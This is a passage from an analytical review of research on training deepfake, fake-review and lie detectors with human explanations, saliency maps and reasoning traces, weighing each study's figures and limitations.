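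In a separate user study, ten people looked at 20 images and chose the best of four explanations for each. By majority vote, they preferred the explanation based on human annotations for 14 images, Qwen3-VL-235B's for four, GPT-4o-mini's for one, and for one that of SIDA, an image detector that writes explanations. If people were equally likely to prefer the human-based explanation or Qwen's, the human-based one would be chosen for at least 14 of the 18 images where either was preferred only about 1.5% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants chose the explanations they found most convincing and useful, but the study did not measure whether the explanations helped them identify fakes.

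Kuckreja and colleagues tested existing detectors on 1,000 real images and 1,000 fake ones from recent generators and editing programs, including Google's Gemini models, but did not train a detector on their own annotations. SIDA was right 48.1% of the time, and GenBuster++, another detector designed to explain its verdicts, was right 49.9% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, reached 74.5%. Learning to write explanations did not prevent SIDA and GenBuster++ from failing on images from unfamiliar generators. It may not have caused the failure either, because detectors trained without explanations often fail in the same way.

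### What people notice in generated videos

*Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing written explanations, though it uses videos rather than still images. Its dataset contains 4,334 annotations of 3,318 generated videos. Annotators drew a box around each flaw, marked when it began and ended, and in about 63% of cases explained it in writing. They described arms bending like rubber, dancers merging into one another, and a ball vanishing in mid-kick. GPT-4 then made the wording more uniform.

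The annotators again worked only with fakes, but for 6% of the videos, they could not tell whether AI had generated them. The researchers had left out still scenes because people often miss fakes in which nothing moves, so the annotations mostly cover videos with visible mistakes.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on these annotations and an equal number of real videos. The models learned to give a verdict first, followed by the position, starting time and explanation of a flaw. The researchers then repeated the training without the times, without the explanations, or without either. The table shows how often each model correctly told real videos from fake ones:

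| What the training text contained besides the verdict and box | VideoLLaMA3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Time and explanation | 99.4% | 74.7% |
| Explanation | 99.1% | 79.8% |
| Time | 99.2% | 91.3% |
| Neither | 99.6% | 72.3% |

Explanations made almost no difference to VideoLLaMA3. For Qwen2.5-VL, they raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the training text contained no times, but lowered it by 16.6 points when it did. There is no obvious reason for this reversal. The paper gives one result for each combination, so the differences may partly reflect unstable training. All versions also kept the boxes, which are human annotations too, so the experiment does not measure how well either model would have done with only labels.

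VideoLLaMA3's 99% score also calls for some caution, because the real videos came from a different collection and had a lower average resolution than the fakes. A model could learn to separate the two groups by such differences without detecting visual flaws like rubbery arms.

The models were better at describing flaws than at locating them. GPT-4.1 scored VideoLLaMA3's explanations against the human ones, giving an average of 70.6 out of 100. But the overlap between the model's boxes and the annotators' boxes averaged only 33% of their combined area. Some of this mismatch comes from boxes of the wrong size, since the centres were usually fairly close. Still, a written explanation can score well by mentioning a distorted hand, even if the model has marked the wrong part of the picture.

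Fu and colleagues intend their model mainly as a source of rewards for training video generators. A generator trained this way would learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice. If that works, the annotations used to train a detector will also help make the cues it relies on useless.

### Marking suspicious areas

A saliency map shows which regions of an image a person or model relied on. Unlike a written explanation, it can be compared directly with what happens inside a model during training. *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) used this comparison to steer detectors towards the regions that people found informative.

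The researchers recruited 363 people online and showed them pairs of faces, one real and one fake. Half of the fakes came from StyleGAN2, and half from SREFI, a program that blends parts of real faces. Without being told the answers, participants chose which face was real or which was fake, then highlighted the areas that had led to their decision. The researchers collected 10,750 annotations and kept only those that accompanied correct choices. The maps therefore show what people highlighted after choosing correctly on their own, rather than what they would highlight to explain an answer they had been shown.

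Participants were right 69.2% of the time. In an earlier study with the same pairs but no highlighting, people had performed at chance. Having to justify an answer may have made participants look longer and more carefully. But the two studies used different people, and participants weren't randomly assigned to highlight or not, so some of the improvement may have another cause.

If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of 69.2% means that about 45% of the annotations that passed the filter came from lucky guesses. The researchers reduced the influence of these guesses by averaging the annotations for each image, so an area that several people marked counts more than one that a single guesser picked. Averaging does not remove errors that people share.

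The final training set contained 919 real and 902 fake faces. For each image, the method minimises

(1 − α) · ‖human map − model map‖² − α · log p(correct answer).

The first part grows as the model's map differs more from the human one. The second part is the usual loss for label-only training. α controls the balance between them, and Boyd and colleagues set it to 0.5.

The model's map comes from its last layers, where an image network produces many small grids, each showing where it detected a particular pattern. The network gives each grid a weight when it calculates the verdict. Multiplying each grid by its weight and adding the results shows which areas contributed most.

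Suppose a picture has only four areas: eyes, mouth, hair and background. People's map gives them the values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. A model with the map 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 relies mostly on the background, and its loss is about 1.30 even if it gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. A model whose map matches the human one has a loss of only 0.26 at a probability of 60%. Training with this loss can therefore favor a model that is less certain about the training pictures, in the hope that what it learns will also work on other pictures.

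The researchers tested four kinds of image network, training each ten times, on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 fakes from six generators. They compared human maps with ordinary label-only training, both on the original images and on seven times as many. These are the average AUCs for DenseNet, one of the four networks:

| Generator | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, seven times the data | Human maps |
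|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 0.580 | 0.601 | 0.702 |
| StyleGAN | 0.563 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.528 | 0.714 | 0.705 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.489 | 0.581 | 0.614 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.403 | 0.358 | 0.513 |

Across all four networks, training with human maps beat ordinary training in 21 of 24 cases. It also beat training on seven times more data in all but four cases. The exceptions were DenseNet and ResNet on StyleGAN2 and the closely related StyleGAN2-ADA, where more data was slightly better.

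The researchers describe all six generators as unseen, but about half of the fake training images came from StyleGAN2. This helps explain why extra data from the same sources was most useful on StyleGAN2. On StarGANv2, extra data made all four networks worse. Their AUCs fell below 0.4, so they usually scored the real faces as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. From the training images, they had presumably learned to associate fakes with features that were more common in the real faces in this test.

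The researchers also replaced the human maps with masks from a program that finds the face in a picture. The masks helped, but less than the human maps. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) repeated this comparison after searching for the best settings for both. With DenseNet, the average AUC was 0.528 for ordinary training, 0.615 for face masks and 0.714 for human maps. A second automatic variant, labeled "Fine", reached 0.670. Human maps still gave the best results, but much of the improvement over ordinary training did not require them.

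### Does it matter where people looked?

Human maps direct the model to particular areas and also make it concentrate on fewer of them. Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023) tested how much the second effect could achieve on its own in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*.

They measured it by entropy. DenseNet's map is a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If s is the share of the model's attention that a cell receives, and the shares add up to 1, then

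H = −Σ s log s.

The entropy of attention, H, ranges from 0 when one cell receives all the attention to 3.89 when all 49 cells receive equal shares. An ordinary detector had an entropy of about 3.65, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 38 cells. Training on human maps reduced this to 3.30, or about 27 cells. The human maps averaged 3.0, or about 20 cells.

The researchers then trained detectors to concentrate without telling them where. One method matched the average entropy of the human maps. It used a single number from the human data and no information about location. Another simply added the entropy to the loss, so that the model always gained by concentrating more. A third added the logarithm of the entropy, which pushes only about a quarter as hard at the entropy of an ordinary detector. Finally, they combined this gentler method with human maps. They used the same training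 images and test faces as in the CYBORG experiment and trained each version ten times:

| Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.561 |
| Human maps (CYBORG) | 0.636 |
| Match the average entropy of human maps | 0.710 |
| Gentle push towards low entropy | 0.731 |
| Strong push towards low entropy | 0.758 |
| Human maps and gentle push | 0.775 |

All three methods that used no location information did better than human maps alone. The best of them improved on ordinary training by 0.197, compared with 0.075 for the human maps. Much of the apparent benefit of human insight may therefore have come from keeping the model's attention narrow. This would also explain why face masks helped less than human maps, since a mask that covers the whole face does little to narrow attention.

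The locations in the human maps may still add something. Adding the maps to the gentle push raised the average AUC from 0.731 to 0.775, and results varied less from one training run to the next. With ten runs of each, this difference is probably real. The combined method's lead over the strong push was only 0.017, which could easily be due to chance. The combined method also had an advantage because Piland and colleagues tuned the weights of its parts, while the other methods used equal weights.

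The comparison may be somewhat unfair to human maps too, because Piland and colleagues used the original CYBORG settings. With better settings, DenseNet later reached 0.714, about as high as the weakest of the three methods without locations. The training procedures differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap may be smaller than it appears in the table.

Concentration is not always good, either. The highest scores came from models with an entropy between 2.0 and 2.5, which corresponds to about 7 to 12 cells. Under the strong push, some models concentrated much more than this and scored lower.

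None of these methods directs the model to the wrong place. A stricter test would move the human maps to areas such as the hair and background while keeping their shape and entropy. If detectors trained on the displaced maps did just as well, the locations would not matter. Swapping maps between faces would test only whether a map has to come from the same face. The researchers aligned all the faces, so the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same position and a swapped map would still point to them. If swapped maps worked as well, people's marks would amount to a general rule such as "look at the eyes and mouth", which a developer could write down without recruiting 363 people.

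### Low scores and small training sets

The best AUC in the table, 0.775, is modest. By contrast, the machine detector that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used correctly classified 97% of the faces it was shown. StyleGAN2 had generated the fake ones.

The main reason is probably that the training set had only 1,821 faces. Boyd and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that they wanted to show the value of human maps when data is scarce, not to build the best possible detector. Scarcity is a real problem when a new generator appears, but a developer who can use the generator can soon produce as many fakes as they like. All six test generators date from 2021 or earlier, and the detector started near chance, so a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 does not show that human maps would improve a good detector of current images.

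The 2024 paper also covers two tasks for which more data is harder to obtain. The first was to recognise attempts to fool iris scanners, for example with artificial eyes. Human maps raised DenseNet's average AUC from 0.881 to 0.929, and ordinary training needed 2.4 times as much data to match this. The second was to find abnormalities in chest X-rays. The maps came from radiologists' eye movements as they examined the scans, and the AUC rose from 0.734 to 0.762. Ordinary training needed 6.1 times as much data to reach the same result.

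The largest gain came from the maps of online participants, who misjudged three in ten pairs of faces, rather than from the radiologists' maps. This suggests that human maps do not work mainly by passing on expertise. The comparison is not decisive, because the face detector scored close to 0.5 with ordinary training and so had more room to improve. But it fits Piland and colleagues' finding that a detector can benefit from human maps without learning much from what people know.

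## Can human reasoning teach a model to detect lies?

No published study seems to have trained a model on the reasons people write while judging whether someone is lying. Developers have trained many lie detectors on labels alone, prompted language models to reason about lies, and fine-tuned a few models on reasons that other models drafted. Psychologists have tested which ways of reasoning help people detect lies. These experiments give some idea of what a model could gain from human reasoning about lies and which kind would be worth copying.

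### Is there a limit of about 75%?

Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of automated lie detection and combined results for 3,653 models on 97 datasets of written or transcribed statements. They estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% when lies and truths are equally common (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

Newer methods have barely raised this figure. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as lists of numbers, were only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than simple features such as counts of different types of words. Smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers usually fine-tune, did 3.5 points better than simple statistical models, but large language models did 1.2 points worse. Most researchers had only prompted the large models, so this result is weak evidence of what they could learn from training. Testing a model on a different dataset lowered accuracy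 by 4.7 points on average, and in some studies accuracy fell to chance when the subject or culture changed.

Loconte and colleagues think lie detection from words has an accuracy ceiling of 70% to 75%. The structured human methods mentioned earlier also reach 70% or 71%. If unrelated methods all stop at about the same accuracy, the statements may not contain enough information to do better. This would fit Hartwig and Bond's finding that cues to lying are weak.

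However, accuracy can be higher than the average. Results varied widely between models, and the review's own statistical model predicts 82.2% accuracy for datasets in which researchers could verify every statement. That figure is not directly comparable with 74.4%, because it also reflects datasets with unequal numbers of lies and truths. The methods with similar averages were also tested on different statements, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

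Wrong labels can create an apparent ceiling too. If a detector is right about a share a of the statements, and a share e of the labels are wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e.

A detector that is 80% accurate would score only 74% if 10% of the labels were wrong. Other flaws in the data raise the score. If the lies come from one group of people and the truths from another, a model can score well by telling the groups apart without detecting lies. The real limit could therefore be higher or lower than 75%, and better models alone will not show which.

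### When the label is someone's impression

Only 36 of the 289 reports in the review (12.5%) used tasks that let researchers check what people said, such as describing an object or a video. The datasets mentioned earlier that take their labels from human raters' impressions are at the other extreme. The review's statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8% for datasets with such unreliable labels.

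The figure does not show that copying people's judgments ruins a lie detector, because accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's labels. If those labels come from raters who judge 54% of statements correctly, a model that reproduces their judgments perfectly would score 100% while being right 54% of the time. Copying people raises measured accuracy in such a dataset, whether or not it makes the model better at detecting lies.

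The figure is also implausible as a measure of performance. If lies and truths were equally common, reversing the answers of a detector that is right 12.8% of the time would make it right 87.2% of the time.

The likely explanation is statistical. The 12.8% is a regression estimate, not the average score of real detectors. The regression tries to separate the effect of the labels from the effects of other features, including where the statements came from. Nearly all the datasets with these labels consist of material that researchers found online, and hardly any come from laboratory experiments. The regression therefore cannot show whether the labels or something else about those datasets made the difference, yet it uses its estimate to predict results for combinations that barely exist in the data. Loconte and colleagues warn about this in a note to their table. To measure the effect of training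 on human judgments, a researcher would need statements that have both those judgments and verified labels, and would have to train on the former and test on the latter.

Court verdicts are probably more reliable labels than viewers' impressions, but less reliable than verified facts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular collection of 121 video clips from real trials. The collection's makers labeled clips deceptive after a guilty verdict, and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. Courts see far more evidence than a short clip contains, but they can disbelieve an honest witness, so a model trained on verdicts may partly learn what makes people sound credible in court.

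### Some human reasoning is better than intuition

A person who judges by intuition can use any cue, including misleading ones, while structured methods limit the choice. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a trained assessor checks a statement against 19 criteria, such as whether it has a logical structure, contains many details and quotes what people said. Forensic assessors in many countries use it, including to evaluate allegations of sexual abuse. Reality Monitoring is based on the idea that memories of real events differ from invented ones, so assessors look for details of what the speaker saw and felt and where things were.

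People can also detect lies with an even simpler rule, which is to judge a statement only by how much detail it gives about people, places and times (University of Amsterdam, 2023). *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged handwritten statements, transcripts, and recorded or live interviews. People who used any cues they liked performed at chance, but those told to consider only detail could consistently tell lies from truths.

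People were worse at telling lies from truth when they considered more cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk report in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* that people in the eighth study who rated only detail were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory. In the ninth study, accuracy was 66.4% with an explicit rule for turning the detail rating into an answer and 59.1% with several cues. The evidence from the eighth study is weak, since its results are only about 2.5 times as likely if the single cue helps as if it makes no difference. For the ninth study, the ratio is about 8.

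| How people or models judged statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, unaided (Bond and DePaulo) | 54% |
| Checking for details that someone could verify | 59.7% |
| People using only detail, with an explicit rule (one study) | 66.4% |
| Criteria-Based Content Analysis or Reality Monitoring | about 70% |
| Interviews that make lying harder | 71% |
| Trained models, on average | 74.4% |

These figures come from different sets of statements, so small differences between them mean little. The manual methods may also be less accurate than their figures suggest. According to Loconte and colleagues, researchers often tested them on small samples and measured accuracy on the same statements they had used to set the cut-off between lies and truths. Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment* (2021) after simulations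 raised doubts about whether pooled results are reliable when the underlying studies are biased.

The kind of human reasoning used for training still matters. Asking untrained volunteers to assess only how detailed a statement is would probably produce more useful training data than asking them to explain their intuitive judgments.

But once researchers know that detail is a useful cue, they can measure it with software and weight it statistically, as Goldberg recommended, instead of teaching it through human explanations. In their paper on whether people accept an AI model's verdicts, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues report an experiment that compared this approach with a less restricted one. Models using features from psychological theories reached 69.4% accuracy on interview transcripts, ten percentage points higher than experts had on the same material. Models using features derived from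 the data reached 77.3%. Psychologists' ideas about lying were therefore a much better guide than their unaided judgments, but they left out some useful information.

### Language models already know the theories

Language models are trained on plenty of text about lying, so they can produce human-like reasons without training on new explanations. Miah and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o on transcripts of the courtroom clips, transcripts of people describing someone they liked or disliked, and real and fake hotel reviews. The models gave either an answer alone or an answer followed by an explanation. Asking for explanations lowered all three models' performance on the courtroom transcripts, but occasionally helped a little on the other two datasets.

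The models gave their explanations after their answers, so the change in instructions must have affected the answers themselves. The researchers also tried having the models reason first, but preferred to ask for explanations afterwards, partly because the models performed better that way.

They then looked at which cues the models mentioned, and how often the accompanying answers were right. These are the results for LLaMA 3.1, with the number of answers in brackets:

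| Cue in the explanation | Courtroom | Descriptions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific details | 86% (29) | 58% (52) | 65% (1,091) |
| Vagueness | 79% (14) | 31% (16) | 63% (117) |
| Filler words such as "um" | 84% (25) | 61% (28) | – |
| Justifying oneself | 43% (23) | 69% (13) | 42% (27) |

How well a cue indicates lying seems to depend on the setting, though many of the numbers are small and a model may mention a cue that did not affect its answer. LLaMA labeled all 16 vague descriptions of people as lies, but 11 were true. In one, a speaker said that friends had stopped spending time with someone for "that whole reason" without giving the reason. People often talk like this when they are honest. A lack of detail is more suspicious in court, where witnesses describe particular events and places.

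The models give reasons that resemble those in the structured methods, but a trained assessor would also consider the kind of statement being judged. A model trained on explanations from one setting might learn to use a cue without learning when to ignore it.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave theories of deception directly to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the older GPT-4o and Llama 3. They used seven theories and, where possible, asked each theory's developers to choose the most important publications. For each of 700 statements, a search program found six relevant passages from the publications on one theory and added them to the model's instructions. The models also judged the same statements without the passages.

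Accuracy was 54.5% with the six extra passages and 54.6% without them, about the same as for unaided people. The instructions summarised the theory's main principles in both conditions, so the experiment shows that the extra passages did not help but cannot show whether the theory itself does.

The choice of theory made some difference to accuracy. Models told to look for details and complications did best, at 58.8%, and those using interpersonal deception theory, which focuses on how speakers and listeners interact, did worst, at 50.9%. The choice of theory had a much larger effect on how often models judged statements to be true. They judged 88.1% of statements true under truth-default theory, but only 32.2% under the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as suspicious.

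Such different models can be equally accurate. If half the statements are lies and both models are right 54.6% of the time, the first would recognise about 93% of truths but 16% of lies, and the second about 37% of truths and 72% of lies. The theory has changed how readily the model suspects a lie, but has not helped it tell lies from truths.

This makes it difficult to tell whether models have inherited people's truth bias. According to Markowitz and Levine, earlier experiments found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost everything to be truthful, even when the instructions encouraged suspicion. A later Google model also tended to judge people's opinions about their friends to be truthful, but it judged most students in interviews about cheating to be lying. Telling it to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most truth-biased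 of the four models in the 2026 experiment, and also the most accurate. A fixed habit copied from people would not normally reverse with the topic or the theory, so the bias may depend more on how the model classifies the statement.

The theories also performed very differently from one dataset to another. On one set of interviews in which students denied cheating, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73%. A score of 30% suggests that a model used cues the wrong way round, but it could also result from a strong bias towards the rarer answer. Markowitz and Levine used every available statement from the smaller datasets, so lies and truths may not have been equally common.

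All these models worked from prompts. Without correct answers for a set of statements, a model can't learn which of its many theories applies to them. The results also may not hold for newer or more capable models.

### Training on reasons that people only corrected

The closest experiments to trace training use video. In *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote almost all the training text. One model described the audio in each clip, and GPT-4o described the visuals and combined the descriptions into an argument. Two people then corrected invented observations and faulty logic. GPT-4o paraphrased the results, automated filters removed some of them, and people reviewed the text again. DecepGPT learned to describe the visuals and the audio, then give its reasoning and finally its answer.

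In *DeceptionX*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a similar mix of machine drafting and human checking for 2,320 videos, then applied reinforcement learning. The model earned 1.5 points for a correct answer and lost one point for a wrong one, with further rewards for the right format and for evidence that resembled the reference text.

In both projects, the annotators could check whether a speaker looked away or hesitated, but not whether lying was the cause.

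Both papers report results on game-show contestants telling stories, laboratory volunteers describing pictures, and the videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked. The last column gives the average when researchers trained a model on two of these datasets and tested it on the third.

| Model | Game show | Pictures | Descriptions of people | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 62.1% | 53.4% | 51.9% | – |
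| Best label-only detector | 68.1% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| DeceptionX | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.6% | 57.0% |
| DecepGPT without its two new components | 67.2% | 57.7% | 53.8% | – |
| DecepGPT | 73.2% | 63.5% | 61.3% | 60.1% |

Both new models beat the best label-only detectors in every column, but the written reasons may not explain the improvement. DecepGPT has two added components, one to make its combined sound and video features more stable and one to stop it from relying too heavily on either. Without these components, it still learned from the written reasons but did worse than the best label-only detector on all three datasets. This is only indirect evidence against the reasons, because the label-only detectors are very different networks and Huang and colleagues did not train the same model without the reasons.

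Zhang, Ye and colleagues come somewhat closer to an answer. Removing their three-stage training lowered accuracy by about four points on each dataset. But the stages include learning to describe sound and video, learning from the written reasons, and reinforcement learning, so any of them could have caused the improvement.

The cues that DeceptionX wrote down matched the reference text about equally well on all three datasets (80.3%, 78.6% and 78.7%), but its accuracy was about nine points lower on the second and third datasets than on the first. Learning to describe the expected cues evidently did not ensure that those cues were useful for detecting lies.

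Huang and colleagues also collected 1,695 clips from versions of the television game *To Tell the Truth* in four countries. In each game, one contestant has the stated profession and two are impostors, and the show reveals who is genuine, so the labels are unusually reliable. When trained and tested on clips from the same country, DecepGPT averaged 62.6%. But two-thirds of the clips show impostors, so always answering "deceptive" would be right 66.7% of the time if the test clips had the same proportions.

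Human reasoning might be more useful if the model had facts to reason about. *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a task in which a model receives a suspected lie and basic facts about the situation, then explains how the statement contradicts the facts and why the speaker might want to lie. Readers can check such an explanation against the facts, which they can't do with a claim that a brief smile reveals guilt. The task doesn't depend on cues in the speaker's behaviour, which is probably an advantage.

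### Fake reviews

Researchers who study fake reviews can have the fakes written for them, which gives them more reliable labels than most studies of lying have. In 2011, Ott and colleagues published a collection of hotel reviews from travel websites, together with fake ones they had paid people to write. The version that Miah and colleagues used has 800 of each.

The researchers know where every review came from, but Loconte and colleagues note that the real reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A detector may therefore learn to recognise how the two groups write instead of how people write about hotels they have never visited. This matters for the field because Ott and colleagues' data appears in about a quarter of the reports in the review.

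Miah and colleagues' results are consistent with such a shortcut. LLaMA 3.1 reached 92.3% after label-only training on these reviews, while GPT-4o reached 74.5% with a few examples in its instructions. The researchers also found that about seven of the ten reviews most similar to a fake one were fake too. The paid writers evidently wrote similar reviews, and a trained model can use that similarity even if it has nothing to do with dishonesty.

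The models' explanations were less reliable. For 86 reviews, LLaMA's explanation cited how specific the details were. It labeled all 67 reviews that lacked detail as fake, although 13 were genuine. It labeled the other 19 as genuine because they were detailed, but seven were fake, and people paid to invent a hotel stay can easily invent details too.

Language models can now write fake reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more. They instructed it to vary the length, include occasional spelling mistakes and avoid sounding too formal. They then asked 288 adults in the UK whether a person or AI had written each review. People were right 50.8% of the time, recognising 65.8% of the real reviews and 35.8% of the fakes.

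Seven language models did no better, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. Together they caught only about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 labelled every review real, and o1 almost never recognised its own writing. The models' average confidence was 86%, compared with 67% for the people.

The test had only fifty reviews, and the models had no training for it. Meng and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a fine-tuned detector worked well on AI-written reviews that people struggled to recognise, although other researchers found that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Nobody confirmed that the Amazon reviewers were honest, or even that they had used the products, so the labels are better evidence of who wrote a review than of whether it is true.

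People and models were both close to guessing, but they made different mistakes. People were more likely to call a review fake the more stars it gave, apparently because it seemed too good to be true. The models tended to believe longer reviews. Neither habit helped, because the genuine reviews gave more stars on average than the fakes (4.4 against 3.9) and were shorter (36 words against 66). With so few reviews, though, these differences could be due to chance.

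Training a model on these participants' reasons could therefore teach it a mistake it did not already make. Removing wrong answers would not prevent this, because enthusiasm, like breathing in the earlier example, is an unreliable cue that the filter would make look perfectly reliable.

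## Does reasoning in human terms limit what a model can learn?

Even correct human reasons could limit what a model learns, because a trace contains only what a person noticed and put into words. The most useful evidence may be something people can't see or hear, or can perceive but not describe. A model that learns to reason like its annotators may also never try a better method. Any of these limits could restrict the reasons a model writes without making its answers less accurate.

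### What detectors pick up

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) examines three detectors trained on labels alone. All three use WavLM, a model that turns speech into numbers, but each processes those numbers with a different network (AASIST, CA-MHFA or SLS). Their equal error rates on ASVspoof 5 are 4.1%, 5.3% and 4.0%, respectively.

The researchers used Integrated Gradients to find out what drives the scores. The method starts from the average representation of genuine speech, changes it step by step into the representation of one recording, and adds up how much each moment contributes to the change in the score. This gives a value for roughly every 20 milliseconds. Three experts in synthetic speech then listened to 100 recordings and described what they heard at the moments with the highest values.

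The three detectors used different evidence. AASIST responded mainly to background sound and stretches without speech, and often treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA responded to brief faults in individual speech sounds, such as a robotic "s". SLS responded to the boundaries between words, missing frequencies, and words that ended without a natural echo.

The researchers checked these descriptions by masking the evidence. To test silence, they replaced 90% of the representation of each non-speech moment with the average representation of genuine silence. With its threshold unchanged, AASIST then accepted 99.99% of the fakes as genuine, up from 4.06%. SLS accepted 47%, and CA-MHFA 5.5%.

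Silence has a large influence on AASIST's scores. But AASIST's equal error rate, which allows for a new threshold, rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%. The masking made nearly every clip look more genuine, but AASIST could still separate real clips from fake ones, using either the speech or the tenth of the silence that remained.

Another test fits the descriptions less well. Smoothing over the loudest speech sounds should have harmed CA-MHFA most, but its error rate hardly changed, while AASIST's rose to 17.8%. The researchers suggest that CA-MHFA used other consonants instead, and that AASIST counted the smoothing itself as a sign of fake speech.

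The experts described much of the evidence in ordinary words, so none of this shows that it is inaudible. But they had headphones, a picture of each recording's frequencies and a map of where to listen, and they spent about 24 minutes on each of the 100 recordings. Dvirniak and colleagues' listeners had no map and wrote only short comments. A developer could use detectors to find the relevant moments, then ask people to describe them.

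Traces can also include information that no listener could report. Chen and colleagues trained their detector on machine-written traces that contained measurements of pitch and pauses, which software can make more precisely than a person.

A detector trained on labels can still make the mistakes people make. All three detectors tended to treat a natural breath as evidence of a genuine speaker, and Staněk and colleagues report that fakes with convincing breaths can fool them. Warren and colleagues' listeners had the same weakness. So when HIR-SDD classifies a modern synthetic voice as genuine, human explanations aren't necessarily the cause.

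### Which evidence lasts longer?

Some of this evidence may disappear with the next generator, starting with clean silence, which anyone can cover with background noise. These cues also fail in ordinary conditions. All three detectors often mistook heavily compressed genuine recordings for fakes, apparently because compression flattens the sound in ways that resemble synthetic speech.

Faults that people notice could last longer if they are harder to remove. A speech generator has to interpret the text to some extent to read an abbreviation or stress a sentence correctly, and adding noise won't correct such mistakes.

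However, visible faults disappear too. Hopf and colleagues gave their image detector a picture made with a Google Gemini model, and it reported "no visible indicators of a deepfake". ChatGPT also failed to recognise the fake. The researchers note that the picture had none of the usual signs, such as overly smooth textures or inconsistent lighting.

Staněk and colleagues did not test whether their detectors' cues still appear in the output of newer generators. To compare the two kinds of evidence, researchers could train one detector on faults that people reported and another on labels, using only generators released before a certain date. They could then test both detectors on generators from each later year.

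### Things that are hard to put into words

People often recognise a face without being able to say how. In a 1990 experiment, people who described a face were worse at recognising it afterwards than people who had not. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. The effect does not seem to apply to things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement, so it may matter more for voices and faces than for lies in a transcript.

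Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether written reasoning harms language models in the same way. They chose six tasks in which psychologists had found that verbal thinking makes people worse, and had models answer either directly or after reasoning step by step. They expected reasoning to harm the models in three of the tasks:

- **Artificial grammars.** The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Guessing would be right half the time.
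- **Faces.** The model saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures of people who all fitted the same verbal description. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.
- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each answer. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, but only the vehicle's unique colour identified it every time.

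In the other three tasks, the researchers expected models to differ from people. A model can reread a long list of facts that a person would forget, for example, and it has no experience of tilting a glass that reasoning could disrupt. Three models did all six tasks, and this table shows their results without and with reasoning:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
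| Artificial grammars | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Faces | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Rules with exceptions (rounds needed) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Spotting contradictions | 53.2% → 93.9% | 62.7% → 58.8% | 65.2% → 67.5% |
| Water in tilted glasses | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Choosing the best flat | 80% → 87% | 72% → 84% | 81% → 95% |

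(The figures for contradictions come from the largest of three sets of sentences, and those for flats from the choices with the clearest best option.)

Reasoning hurt performance in eight of the nine results for the first three tasks. The vehicle task is especially relevant to detection. Without reasoning, GPT-4o usually sorted every vehicle correctly by the second or third round. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score from following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. A listener who writes "I can hear breathing, so this is human" is using the same kind of rule.

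In the 2025 conference version, Liu and colleagues called the effects in the other three tasks "mixed". They also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that always reasons before answering. On a sample of the grammar problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning and o1-preview scored 57.7%. These are different models, though, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

### Newer models

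The models in these experiments date from 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated the six tasks with current models. Later experiments on related tasks suggest that reasoning still hurts performance in some kinds of perception but not in others.

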